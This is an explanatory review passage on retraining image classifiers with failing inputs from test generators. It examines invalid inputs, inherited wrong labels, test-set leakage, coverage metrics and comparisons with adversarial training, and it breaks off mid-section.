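# Retraining Neural Networks on Generated Failing Inputs, and What Happens When Many of Those Inputs Are Invalid

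## What does it mean to retrain a network on the failures a test generator finds?

Retraining on generated failures is a way to repair a neural network. A program called a test generator makes new inputs in search of ones the network gets wrong, and developers add those inputs to the training data and train the network again. The practice grew out of software testing. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) traces one large branch of neural-network testing back to 2017 and reviews 89 papers in that branch alone. The method is attractive because a generator can produce thousands of labelled examples of a network's mistakes without anyone labelling them by hand. But this also means that nobody has checked whether the labels are correct, or even whether the new inputs show anything at all.

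A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. The usual teaching example is MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each image, the network outputs ten numbers, its confidence in each digit from 0 to 9, and the digit with the highest confidence is its answer. A loss function measures how far those numbers are from the right label. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over the training images. Developers then run the network on the test images, which were not used in training, and report the share it labels correctly. That share is high on MNIST. The smallest network in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) has only 7,206 weights and labels 98.66% of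 the test images correctly. But the test images come from the same collection as the training images, so a high score is weak evidence about digits that look different, which test generators are designed to supply.

### One digit, from seed to retrained network

Take a handwritten 9 that the classifier labels correctly. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, built a generator that would treat it as follows. The 9 is the seed, the existing input from which the new one will come. A variational autoencoder (a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short list of numbers while the other turns such lists back into images) encodes the 9 as 400 numbers. The generator adds a little random noise to the list to make 25 variants, turns each into a picture, and runs the classifier on it. Every picture gets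 a score:

score = confidence in "9" − highest confidence in any other digit

If the classifier gives a variant 0.55 for "9" and 0.40 for "4", the variant scores 0.15. The generator keeps the ten lowest-scoring variants, splices pairs of them together and adds more noise, repeating this for up to 250 rounds. When a round brings no improvement, the generator doubles the noise. It stops at the first variant that scores below zero, because the classifier then ranks another digit highest.

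No person has looked at this picture, so its correct label is unknown. Testers call this the oracle problem, and they usually get around it by giving the new picture the seed's label, assuming the alteration did not change what the picture shows. The picture counts as a failing input because the classifier's output, say 4, differs from the seed's label, 9. Maryam and colleagues ran the search from 99 MNIST seeds at two noise settings. At the stronger setting, they got a failing input from every seed, after 63 rounds on average. At the weaker setting, with a tenth of the noise, they got four failing inputs.

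Other generators create inputs in other ways. DeepXplore, one of the earliest, changes the pixels directly, brightening the image or covering parts of it. DeepJanus redraws the digit as a vector outline and moves the control points. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, which uses no seed picture. It starts from random noise and steers an image-generating model until the classifier errs. Without a seed picture, the expected label has to come from somewhere else. In the diffusion models that Maryam and colleagues tested, it is the class named in the text prompt.

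Maryam and colleagues stop at collecting failures. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), whose generator is called CLOVER, describes the remaining steps. Developers pool the failing inputs from many seeds, add them with their inherited labels to the original training data, and retrain the network with every other setting unchanged. They then measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network gets right, and robust accuracy, the share of altered images that it gets right. The improvement that papers report is the difference in robust accuracy before and after retraining.

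A figure for robust accuracy means little without the name of the method that altered the images. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines robust accuracy as accuracy on the images that a stated attack produces from a separate validation set. For example, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network scored 46% against their strongest attack and more than 64% against weaker attacks that did not use its weights.

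Clean accuracy tends to fall as more failures are added to the training set, so researchers set limits. According to Wang and colleagues, the common limits are a change in clean accuracy of no more than 1%, or added inputs equal to at most a tenth of the training set, which would be 6,000 images for MNIST.

### Three ways of training on the failures

Write *D* for the original training data, a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) of an input and its right label. Write *T* for the failing inputs, pairs in which *y* is the label inherited from the seed. Retraining in the plain sense minimises the average loss over the two sets together:

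$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|D\cup T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D\cup T} L(\theta,x,y)$$

Here θ are the weights and *L* is the loss. The formula treats every pair alike, so a wrong label in *T* affects the weights in the same way as a wrong label in *D*. Some developers repeat the process. The RobOT procedure of Wang and colleagues generates a set *T* against the current network, merges it into *D*, retrains, and checks robust accuracy on the validation set, repeating these steps until that accuracy reaches a level the user set in advance.

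Training on the union can start from scratch or from the existing weights. Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* that if training starts from scratch, random starting weights and the randomness of training may produce a network drastically different from the one that needed repair. The new network may lack good properties that the old one had.

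Fine-tuning mainly on *T* continues training the existing weights for a short time on the failures, with few or none of the original examples mixed in. If the objective leaves out *D* entirely, nothing in it penalizes the network for forgetting what it had already learned. Tanno and colleagues require a successful repair to improve performance on the failures and on similar future cases, and to keep performance on the rest of the test data about the same as before. An objective built on *T* alone covers only the first requirement.

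Adversarial training has no stored set *T*. Mądry and colleagues gave it what has become the standard form:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

For a given image *x*, the inner maximisation searches for the alteration δ, within a permitted set *S*, that makes the loss as large as possible. Typically, *S* allows each pixel to change by no more than a small fixed amount. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. In practice, the search for δ takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss, and moves δ back into *S* whenever a step takes it outside. Training repeats this search using the network's current weights.

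Adversarial training differs from retraining on *D* ∪ *T* in two ways. First, it computes the attack against the current weights as they change, whereas a stored *T* holds only failures of the original network. The retrained network will have failures of its own, which *T* may not contain. Second, because *S* is small in adversarial training, an altered 9 is almost certainly still a 9 and can safely keep its label. A generator that works on a compressed list of numbers can change the digit's shape, so the inherited label may be wrong.

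### Why this is not like fixing a program

When a program fails a test, a programmer finds the faulty code, edits it and runs the same test again. The test both exposes the fault and confirms the repair. In the CLOVER paper, Wang and colleagues compare this with retraining a neural network, where developers add the failing inputs and their expected answers to the training data. The retrained network may simply have memorised those answers, so passing the old tests gives developers what the paper calls "a false sense of robustness". To confirm the repair, they need a different set of altered inputs that was not used in the retraining.

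A failing input is also less clearly useful for a network than for ordinary software, where fixing the bug it reveals improves the program. The RobOT paper argues that one can judge how useful a test is for a network only after retraining, which may not improve robustness.

Unlike a programmer's one-line fix, retraining can change every weight in the network at once, so an image that the old network labelled correctly may be mislabelled afterwards. Engineers call this a regression. *Arachne* (2019) compares retraining with a repair method that searches for changes to a limited part of the network. Retraining corrected more inputs, but it also broke more inputs in classes that the repair was not meant to affect. Overall accuracy can hide these regressions. On one model's training data, it rose from 0.8526 to 0.8551 despite them. *NeuRecover* (2022), which presents another targeted repair method,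 reports a similar trade-off. It recommends retraining when improvement on any of the failures is welcome and some regressions are acceptable, conditions that fit many uses but fit a braking system poorly.

A well-written program can also reject invalid input, as when a square root routine reports an error for a negative number. An MNIST classifier cannot. It returns a digit for any grid of 28 by 28 pixels, whatever the grid shows, and a generator can record that digit as a failure.

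### What can be wrong with a generated input

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human who knows the domain can recognise it and confidently give it a label from that domain. A generated input can be a bad test in several ways. It may be unrecognisable, as when DeepXplore brightened some digits until only an almost white square remained. It may lie outside the domain, like a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier, which has no correct label for it. Or the label it inherits from the generator may be wrong. One generator in their study started from the label 5 and produced a house number that people read as a 1. A classifier that answers "1" is correct, but the generator records a failure, and retraining on that input pushes the network towards classifying a 1 as a 5.

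Riccio and Tonella count that last picture as valid, because people can read it, and they record separately that its original label no longer applies. This division is reasonable for testing, but for retraining, an input with the wrong label is as invalid as a blank square and perhaps more harmful. An unrealistic input can still have the right label. For example, a digitally edited dog may look unlike any real animal and still be recognisable as a dog, even though the classifier will never be given such a picture in use.

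The two best-known counts of invalid inputs seem to disagree, largely because they measure different things. Riccio and Tonella showed failing inputs from five generators to 220 people, with two people judging each picture, and set aside the pictures on which the two disagreed. On MNIST, people judged 96% of the pictures valid on average. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the figure was about 15 points lower, and only 38% of the valid pictures still showed the digit named by the inherited label. For the generator Sinvad, 90% of the SVHN pictures were valid, but only 9% of those still matched their label. Dola and colleagues instead used a validator, an automatic check that accepts or rejects inputs. Theirs was a generative model that estimates how well an input fits the training data. It rejected 42% of the inputs from three generators on average, and every input from one of them,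 DeepConcolic. The count depends on the model used as the validator. With a different model, the share of the generator DLFuzz's MNIST inputs that were rejected rose from at most 46% to 100%. An input can also fit the training data poorly and still be readable. When Riccio and Tonella ran Dola and colleagues' validator on DeepXplore's digits, it accepted 35%, while people accepted 81%. Every MNIST image has a black background, and a faint grey haze that no reader would mind was enough for the validator to reject an image. The 42% therefore does not estimate how many inputs people would fail to recognise or, since the validator does not check labels, how many inputs have the wrong label.

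Both studies used a limited variety of seeds and networks (all of Riccio and Tonella's seed digits were labelled 5), so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. The cause of the invalid inputs is more general. The score that guided the search from the handwritten 9 has no term for whether the picture remains a 9. When the classifier misreads a 9, the score drops below zero, just as far as it does when the 9 has turned into a 4 and the classifier reads it correctly. Riccio and Tonella mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which failing inputs were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was good. This would be expected if real mistakes become scarce and the search has to move further from the seed to find a failure.

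Newer image generators still produce invalid inputs. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco, 2026), people inspected 25 generated digits at each of several settings and accepted between 44% and 80% of them, depending on the setting. In the study by Maryam and colleagues, a diffusion model produced 87 failing MNIST inputs at the stronger noise setting. Two assessors agreed that 35 of them were digits, and 12 of those 35 kept their label. The same kind of model did better on photographs of pizza, where 65 of 71 failing inputs at the weaker noise setting were both recognisable and correctly labelled.

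The run that began with the handwritten 9 falls in between. The assessors accepted 73 of its 99 failing inputs as digits, and 36 of those still showed the digit they started from. A developer who added all 99 to the training data would add 37 inputs with wrong labels and 26 that the assessors had rejected or could not agree on. The contamination of *T*, the share of added inputs that are invalid, would be at least 37% and possibly as high as 64%.

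## What gains have been reported, and how were they measured?

Developers add sets like this one to their training data because early papers reported that it helped. Four of those papers, published between 2017 and 2020, helped make retraining a standard part of research on test generators. All four report gains, but the images used to test the retrained networks differed considerably between papers, and in two papers they may have been near-copies of training images.

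### The first reports

*DeepXplore* (2017) labels the images it generates by majority vote among several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an image that all the networks put in the same class and changes it step by step until one network puts it in a different class from the others. At least one network must then be wrong, so the method finds an error without anyone looking at the image. It adds the image to the training data with the label that most of the networks gave it, on the assumption that the majority is more likely to be right.

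DeepXplore added 100 of its generated images to the 60,000 MNIST training images and retrained three small networks for five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It did the same with 100 randomly selected images and with 100 images from an adversarial attack. On average, accuracy improved by 1–3% more with DeepXplore's images than with the others.

The team sensibly compared equal numbers of images, but its description of the experiment omits which images it used to measure accuracy and which seeds the 100 images came from. In the paper's main experiments, the seeds came from the test sets. The size of the gain is also puzzling, because the three networks already labelled 98.33%, 98.59% and 98.96% of the ordinary MNIST test images correctly, so accuracy could rise by at most 1.67 points. A 3-point lead on those images would be possible only if the other two methods lowered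 accuracy, or if the networks started with lower accuracy than the team reports elsewhere.

In the same year, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) presented DeepTest, which generates inputs for networks that steer a car from camera images. It alters frames of recorded driving, for example by using image filters to add rain or fog. These filters don't move the road, so the altered frame keeps the steering angle of the original. The team made rainy and foggy copies of the frames from one recording and added a random 66% of the copies to the original training data. They retrained one network on this data, then tested it on the other 34% of the copies and on the unaltered versions of those frames. The error in the table is the mean squared difference between the network's steering angle and the correct one, so lower is better.

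| Test frames | Error before retraining | Error after retraining | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy copies | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |
| Foggy copies | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Unaltered frames | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |

Tian and colleagues report an improvement of up to 46%, which is how much the error fell on rainy frames. The error in fog fell by nearly as much, and the retrained network handled both kinds of weather about as well as it handled clear frames. But the team compared it only with the original network and did not retrain another on unaltered frames from the same recording, so the table cannot show how much of the gain came from the rain and fog and how much from training on more footage of that road.

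The way the team divided the images makes this doubt serious. Each frame had a rainy copy and a foggy copy. If the team chose the 66% from individual copies rather than whole frames, as their description suggests, about two-thirds of the rainy frames in the test set had a foggy copy in the training data, with the same stretch of road and the same steering angle. Consecutive video frames also look much alike, so even dividing by frame would have left near-duplicates in both sets. Holding out a whole recording would have avoided both problems. Retraining on DeepTest's failures can also reduce accuracy, as it did for an image classifier in *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021).

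### When test images leak into training

Data leakage is overlap between the training data and the test data. With test generators, it usually comes from the seeds, the original inputs that the generator alters. Suppose a developer generates failures from MNIST test images, adds them to the training data, and reports accuracy on the MNIST test images. An altered 9 still has most of the strokes of the 9 it came from. The network can memorise those strokes and label the original correctly without getting any better at other people's 9s, which raises clean accuracy. It also raises robust accuracy if the developer measures that by altering the same seeds again.

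Leakage could explain the most striking result in this literature. *CAGFuzz* (Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione, 2019) uses a pair of networks to convert an image to another style and back, which leaves changes that are supposed to be invisible to the human eye. The team added 65% of the generated images to the training data and tested on the remaining 35% together with the original test set. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 77.26% to 95.96% for the VGG-19 network and from 86.72% to 97.25% for the smaller VGG-16.

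These before-and-after figures come from different test sets. The old VGG-19 scored 77.26% on the original test images alone and 75.86% on the mixture, so the gain on the mixture is even larger, at 20.1 points. The paper does not report the retrained network's accuracy on the original test images alone. It also does not specify which seeds supplied the images for retraining. Its search for errors used test images as seeds. If the retraining did too, the training data contained almost exact copies of the test images with their correct labels, and a 20-point jump would be no surprise. If the seeds were training images, the jump is hard to explain, because near-copies of images the network had already trained on should improve its accuracy very little.

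Zhang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with better controls. They trained networks on only ten MNIST images per class, added one generated image for each, and averaged five runs. Accuracy for one small network rose from 59% to 72.6% with CAGFuzz's images and to 70.6% with images from a standard attack aimed at that network. But the test set had 40 images, four per class, so CAGFuzz's 2-point lead amounts to less than one image.

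In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) examined 30 papers from leading software engineering venues to see how common leakage is. Nine used the generated or selected inputs to improve a network. Seven of those tested the improved network on the same seeds that had supplied the new training data, and the other two set aside part of the test set. None followed the practice that Ghamizi and colleagues recommend, which is to generate inputs only from training images and keep the test set for evaluation. In their own experiment on leakage, one adversarially fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network scored 99.7% on clean images and 96.2% against AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. One would expect scores so close to perfect from a network tested on images it had trained on.

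*DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that picks images from a test set for people to label. Developers can then retrain the network on those images. Because the retrained network has already seen part of the test set, the team also measured accuracy on a separately generated set that contained none of the retraining images, which makes the comparison fairer.

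### Searching for the worst variant during training

Gao, Saha and colleagues, in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), avoided seed leakage by altering only training images to train the network and only test images to test it. Their tool, Sensei, does not collect failures and retrain afterwards. It looks for a new difficult variant of every training image in every epoch, using a genetic search, a method that improves a set of candidates by combining and mutating the best ones:

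1. The network trains for one epoch on the original images. For each image, Sensei draws a random set of recipes, such as "rotate by 10°, shift by 2 pixels, shear by 0.05".
2. At the start of the next epoch, Sensei makes new recipes from the old ones. It either joins two recipes, taking the first few settings from one and the rest from the other, or changes one setting at random. It rejects recipes outside fixed limits, such as 30° of rotation in either direction.
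3. It applies each new recipe to the original image, never to an altered copy, so that the changes do not pile up. It then calculates the current network's loss on each result.
4. The variant with the highest loss takes the image's place in the training data for this epoch. The recipes with the highest losses become the parents of the next set.
5. The network trains for one epoch on the chosen variants, and Sensei returns to step 2.

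Each variant replaces an image, so the training set never grows. In the formula for adversarial training, the permitted recipes are the set *S*, and steps 2 to 4 approximate the inner maximisation. Small uphill steps work for attacks on individual pixels but work poorly for rotations and shifts, where the loss has many separate peaks, so Gao and colleagues use a genetic search instead. A faster version of the tool skips images the network already handles well, which cuts training time by 25% on average.

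The team tested 15 networks on five sets of images and averaged five runs of each experiment. They counted a test image as robustly classified only if the network labelled it correctly under every tested combination of alterations. They compared Sensei with three other methods. The first altered images at random. The second drew ten random variants of each image in each epoch and trained on the one with the highest loss. The third was the usual generate-and-retrain procedure, in which they generated as many variants as Sensei had used, added the worst variant of each image to the training data and retrained for five more epochs. The table gives robust accuracy against combinations of rotation, shift and shear. The figures for random alterations are averages of the results that Gao and colleagues give for individual networks.

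| Images | Ordinary training | Random alterations | Generate and retrain | Worst of ten | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 2.0% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 0.2% | 63.0% | 68.2% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 57.4% | 43.7% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| Faces | 28.7% | 71.6% | 70.2% | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 0.6% | 65.6% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 80.2% |

Sensei did best on every set, but the most useful comparison for judging retraining is with random alterations, in the second and third columns of figures. Generating failing inputs and retraining on them raised robust accuracy greatly over ordinary training. Random alterations, which need no search for failures, raised it by about as much. Retraining was ahead by 3 to 5 points on three sets, slightly behind on faces, and nearly 14 points behind on CIFAR-10. The comparison is slightly unfair to retraining,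 because the retrained networks saw altered images only in their last five epochs, while the networks trained on random alterations saw them throughout. Even so, a paper that compared retraining only with ordinary training would have reported a 76-point gain on traffic signs without showing that random alterations alone gave 71 points.

Clean accuracy rose with Sensei on four of the five sets, for example from 87.98% to 90.93% on CIFAR-10, but fell from 92.77% to 89.53% on the clothing set. Gao and colleagues also tried mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. It raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than Sensei did, to 92.45%, but robust accuracy was still only 1.69%, so clean accuracy can improve with little or no gain in robust accuracy.

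All the robust accuracies in the table were measured on the same kinds of alteration used in training. They show that Sensei makes a network much better at handling rotated, shifted and sheared images, but not how well it would handle rain, blur or a different style of handwriting.

### From weak evidence to strong

Tests of a retrained network range from ones that almost any retrained network would pass to ones that come close to real use.

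The weakest measurement tests the retrained network on the same failing inputs it was retrained on, which it may have memorised. The old network scores 0% on these inputs because the generator kept only those it got wrong, so almost any change to the network would raise the score. Even training again on the original data with different random starting weights would probably correct some of these failures.

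New inputs from the same generator are a better test if they come from seeds that contributed nothing to the training data. Randomly dividing a pool of generated images, as in the CAGFuzz experiment, does not ensure this, because variants of one seed can end up in both the training and test sets. If the retest uses only new inputs that the old network got wrong, as Wang and colleagues advise in the CLOVER paper, the old network still scores 0%. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the new inputs, including those the old network got right, or by running the generator again on the retrained network to see how easily it finds new failures.

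Wrong labels can distort both of these tests. If a generator often turns a 9 into a 4 but keeps the label 9, a network trained on these pictures learns to call some 4s "9". It then scores better on the next batch from the same generator, because that batch contains the same mistake. Its reported robust accuracy would rise even though it has become worse at reading digits.

A network that has only learned the quirks of one generator is less likely to handle inputs from another correctly. If a network trained on images from a variational autoencoder also improves on digits that another program has redrawn from outlines, it has probably learned something more general. But this improvement is not guaranteed, and Guo and colleagues cite a comparison in which retraining on one generator's inputs did not fix the failures that another generator found.

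The strongest evidence comes from naturally occurring hard inputs that people have labelled, such as photographs taken in real fog. Two studies of simulator-based test generators partly meet this standard by testing the retrained networks on real images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) covers city streets and the surface of Mars, and *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) uses the same collection of real Martian images. The networks in these studies mark which parts of a picture show, for example, a car. A simulator draws each scene and supplies the right answer, and an image-generating network then makes the picture look more like a photograph. The 2024 study, whose real test images included 966 from Mars, found that simulator images without the realistic finish gave worse results after retraining. These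 tests show whether generated images help with real ones, but the real images were not selected for difficulty, so an average over them may not reveal whether retraining fixed the rare failures that the generator was built to find.

Each of these results should be reported with clean accuracy, since a network can improve on altered images while getting worse on ordinary ones. The next table gives invented figures for a digit classifier retrained on 1,000 failing inputs. The last column shows a control network trained for just as long with 1,000 randomly altered digits instead.

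| Test images (invented figures) | Before | After retraining on failures | Control with random alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 1,000 failing inputs | 0% | 96% | 30% |
| New images from the same generator | 52% | 84% | 70% |
| Images from a different generator | 60% | 59% | 63% |
| Untidy digits written by people | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Clean test images | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% |

A paper that printed only the top two rows could report gains of 96 and 32 points. The next two rows show that the network did not get better at reading other altered digits or untidy handwriting. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points, within the usual limit of 1%, so the network would pass a check on clean accuracy alone.

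### What to compare the gain with

In the last column of the invented table, random alterations raised the control network's score from 52% to 70% on new images from the same generator. Even on these images, then, the search for failures can account for only 14 of the 32 points gained. A control like this needs to match the retrained network in several ways.

A few more epochs on the original data can improve a network by themselves, so the control should get as many epochs as the retrained network. In Ghamizi and colleagues' sample, nine papers improved a network, and seven of them did not check whether extra training explained the gain. Alternatively, researchers can train the original network until more training no longer helps before adding the failures. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* reports that its CIFAR-10 networks had reached this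 point before retraining.

The number and variety of images also matter. More images usually help, wherever they come from, so the 2024 simulator study drew at most 900 at random from each method's output to keep methods that produced more from having an advantage. The control should also receive the random rotations, crops and colour changes that developers use routinely, since these take almost no effort. Only three of the nine papers used such alterations during retraining. None of the papers that aimed to improve robustness compared its method with adversarial training, the most established way to do so.

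Chance also affects the measured gains, because training is partly random and two runs of the same procedure give somewhat different networks. Sensei's genetic search adds random choices of its own, which is why Gao and colleagues ran each experiment five times. The 2025 simulator study used a paired statistical test, which compares the scores of two networks image by image on the same test set. Such a test can show that one network is better than another, but only repeated runs can show whether retraining again would give the same result.

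### What studies usually measure

Most studies of test generators don't retrain a network on the inputs they generate. In their survey of coverage-guided testing, in which a generator tries to activate as much of the network as possible, Guo and colleagues list 36 studies that report the number or proportion of inputs or failures generated, and 19 that retrain a network. According to the survey, eight of the 19 retrained on the new inputs only, and 11 on the new inputs together with the original training data. This split is approximate, because the survey counts Tian and colleagues' DeepTest among the eight although it also used the original data.

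Studies of classifiers usually report accuracy before and after retraining. The survey's overview of how researchers evaluate generators does not include failures from a different generator or naturally occurring hard inputs. Ghamizi and colleagues also found that none of the papers in their sample measured whether the generated inputs helped a network on data that differed slightly from its training data. A few separate studies have since examined whether coverage-guided testing makes networks more robust, and Guo and colleagues describe the evidence on coverage and model quality as generally discouraging.

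The survey also lists the studies that checked whether their generated inputs were valid, with human reviewers or an automatic measure. Only 8 of the 19 studies that retrained a network appear in those lists. For the other 11, the survey records a change in the network but no check on what share of the added inputs was invalid.

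## Do failures found by coverage-guided testing make a model more robust?

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in a set. Researchers borrowed the idea from software testing, where good tests run every line of code. They hoped that inputs that activate unused neurons would expose hidden faults and make better retraining data.

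Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) argue in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* that the analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is loose. A line of code either runs or does not, but a neuron's output varies continuously, and crossing a threshold need not mean that the network is doing anything new. They also found that the simplest coverage measure quickly reaches its maximum. In one MNIST network, the ordinary training images already activated every neuron at the two lowest thresholds.

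Researchers have therefore devised finer measures. One, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of each neuron's output on the training data into sections and counts the sections that a set of inputs reaches. If a neuron's output ran from 0 to 10 in training and there are ten sections, three inputs that produce 0.4, 0.7 and 6.2 cover two of them. Other measures count outputs outside the training range. Surprise coverage is based on how far the network's internal response to an input lies from its responses to the training data.

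### Coverage also rises when ordinary images are added

Coverage can guide a generator to failures only if inputs that raise coverage are more likely to be failures. Early papers supported this by showing that adding adversarial images to a test set raised its coverage, but adding any images tends to do that. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, checked this on a CIFAR-10 network. A set of 5,000 test images covered 58.53% of the sections. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised the figure to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 ordinary test images instead raised it to 64.50%.

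In their main experiment, Chen and colleagues used nine combinations of dataset and network, covering photographs, driving and speech. For each combination and each attack, they built 500 test sets of a fixed size with random mixtures of ordinary and adversarial inputs, then calculated the correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. For k-multisection coverage, the correlation was positive and at least moderate in only one of 29 cases. It was weakly positive in six, not significant in nine and negative in 13. The best of the five neuron-based measures, which counts neuron outputs above the range seen in training, had a moderate positive correlation in five cases.

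One version of surprise coverage did better, with at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine combinations. But most of the correlations the team rechecked turned negative when they lowered the cut-off above which the measure excludes inputs as irrelevant.

### Coverage and robustness in 100 networks

Chen and colleagues did not retrain any networks, so their results do not rule out that high-coverage inputs are good for repair. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, had already looked at this. They trained 25 networks, 14 on MNIST and 11 on CIFAR-10, and attacked each one in three ways:

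- FGSM changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss.
- JSMA changes only the pixels with the most influence on the answer.
- C&W searches for a small change that produces a confident wrong answer.

The team ran each attack at three settings and pooled the successful images. They added one attack's images at a time to the training data and retrained, which gave three retrained networks for each original, or 75 in all.

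They measured robustness in two ways that do not depend on any particular attack. The Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, so a lower value is better. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that could change the network's answer, so a higher value is better.

To compare coverage with robustness, Dong and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Take any two retrained networks. They agree if the one with the larger rise in coverage also has the larger rise in robustness, and disagree if the order is reversed. Leaving ties aside,

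$$\tau=\frac{\text{agreeing pairs}-\text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Ten networks make 45 pairs. If the two rankings agree on 30 pairs and disagree on 15, τ is (30 − 15)/45, or about 0.33, which the team would class as low. A τ of 1 means the rankings match exactly, and a τ of −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Increases in coverage, by any measure, did not correlate positively with increases in either kind of robustness. The only significant correlation between coverage and robustness was on CIFAR-10, where larger increases in one coverage measure went with smaller gains in the CLEVER score. Networks that kept more of the original network's correct answers tended to gain more on that score, with a moderate correlation on CIFAR-10.

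The images added in this study came from attacks rather than a coverage-guided tool, and their coverage varied only as a by-product, so the result does not directly test the images that such a tool would select. The team also accepted a retrained network only if its test accuracy was above 98% on MNIST or above 85% on CIFAR-10, so any retraining that badly damaged clean accuracy would be missing from the results.

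A correlation near zero also doesn't mean that retraining failed. If all 75 networks had become much more robust by similar amounts, coverage could still have failed to predict which gained most.

### Coverage-guided retraining against adversarial training

Yan and colleagues came closer to testing the tools themselves, using eight networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They first enlarged the training set in ten steps, adding 250 generated images that raised coverage and retraining the networks each time. Coverage grew throughout, but none of their 11 robustness measures improved steadily with it.

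They then retrained one copy of each network on the original data mixed with images from coverage-guided generators. They put another copy through adversarial training with PGD (projected gradient descent), the attack by repeated small steps that Mądry and colleagues used. They tested both copies on clean images, under PGD attack, and on images from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator that makes changes such as rotating, blurring or brightening an image. The table gives accuracy after training for three of the networks, with the change from the original network in percentage points.

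| Network | Training | Clean images | DeepHunter images | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Coverage-guided | 98.7% (+0.09) | 90.3% (+2.37) | 0% (0) |
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | Adversarial | 97.6% (−1.07) | 91.3% (+3.4) | 19.2% (+19.2) |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Coverage-guided | 75.4% (−16.4) | 60.5% (+1.4) | 0.13% (+0.13) |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 86.7% (−5.04) | 57.5% (−1.7) | 36.6% (+36.6) |
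| SADL-1 (SVHN) | Coverage-guided | 93.97% (+4.27) | 82.95% (+6.9) | 0% (0) |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | Adversarial | 85.8% (−3.9) | 71.25% (−4.8) | 46.6% (+46.6) |

Coverage-guided retraining gave almost no protection against PGD. Seven of the eight networks still scored 1.1% or less, while adversarial training brought all eight to between 9.6% and 50.6%. On DeepHunter's images, coverage-guided retraining usually did better than adversarial training. It improved seven networks by 1.1 to 6.9 points, while adversarial training made five networks worse. Yan and colleagues conclude that each method protects mainly against the kind of alteration it trains on.

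Adversarial training looks far stronger in the table partly because the networks' accuracy under PGD started at or near 0%, whereas LeNet-1 already labelled about 88% of DeepHunter's images correctly. The share of errors removed is a fairer comparison. For SADL-1, coverage-guided retraining removed about 29% of the errors on DeepHunter's images, and adversarial training removed about 47% of those under PGD. Adversarial training is still ahead on this measure, but by much less than in the raw gains.

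The clean accuracy of the eighth network, a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, fell by 82.8 points to 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the size of DeepHunter's alterations, which they say made it hard for retraining to converge. Images altered that heavily may also have been invalid. Neither this network nor the ResNet-20 in the table would have met Dong and colleagues' 85% threshold.

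The paper does not make clear how closely the retraining images matched the test images. According to its plan, the retraining images come from DeepXplore and a surprise-based method, but its discussion of the results refers to DeepHunter. The study also did not retrain a control network on images altered in the same ways but without coverage guidance. Coverage guidance may therefore have contributed nothing to the gains on DeepHunter's images.

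### Failures that raise coverage and failures that do not

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested coverage more directly as part of a replication of Yan and colleagues' study. They added a set of satellite photographs and a larger network, and retrained in rounds, as a development team might. In each round, DeepHunter altered a portion of the training images, and the team selected the altered images that the current network got wrong. They retrained only on failures that activated new parts of the network in one version of the experiment, and only on failures that did not in the other.

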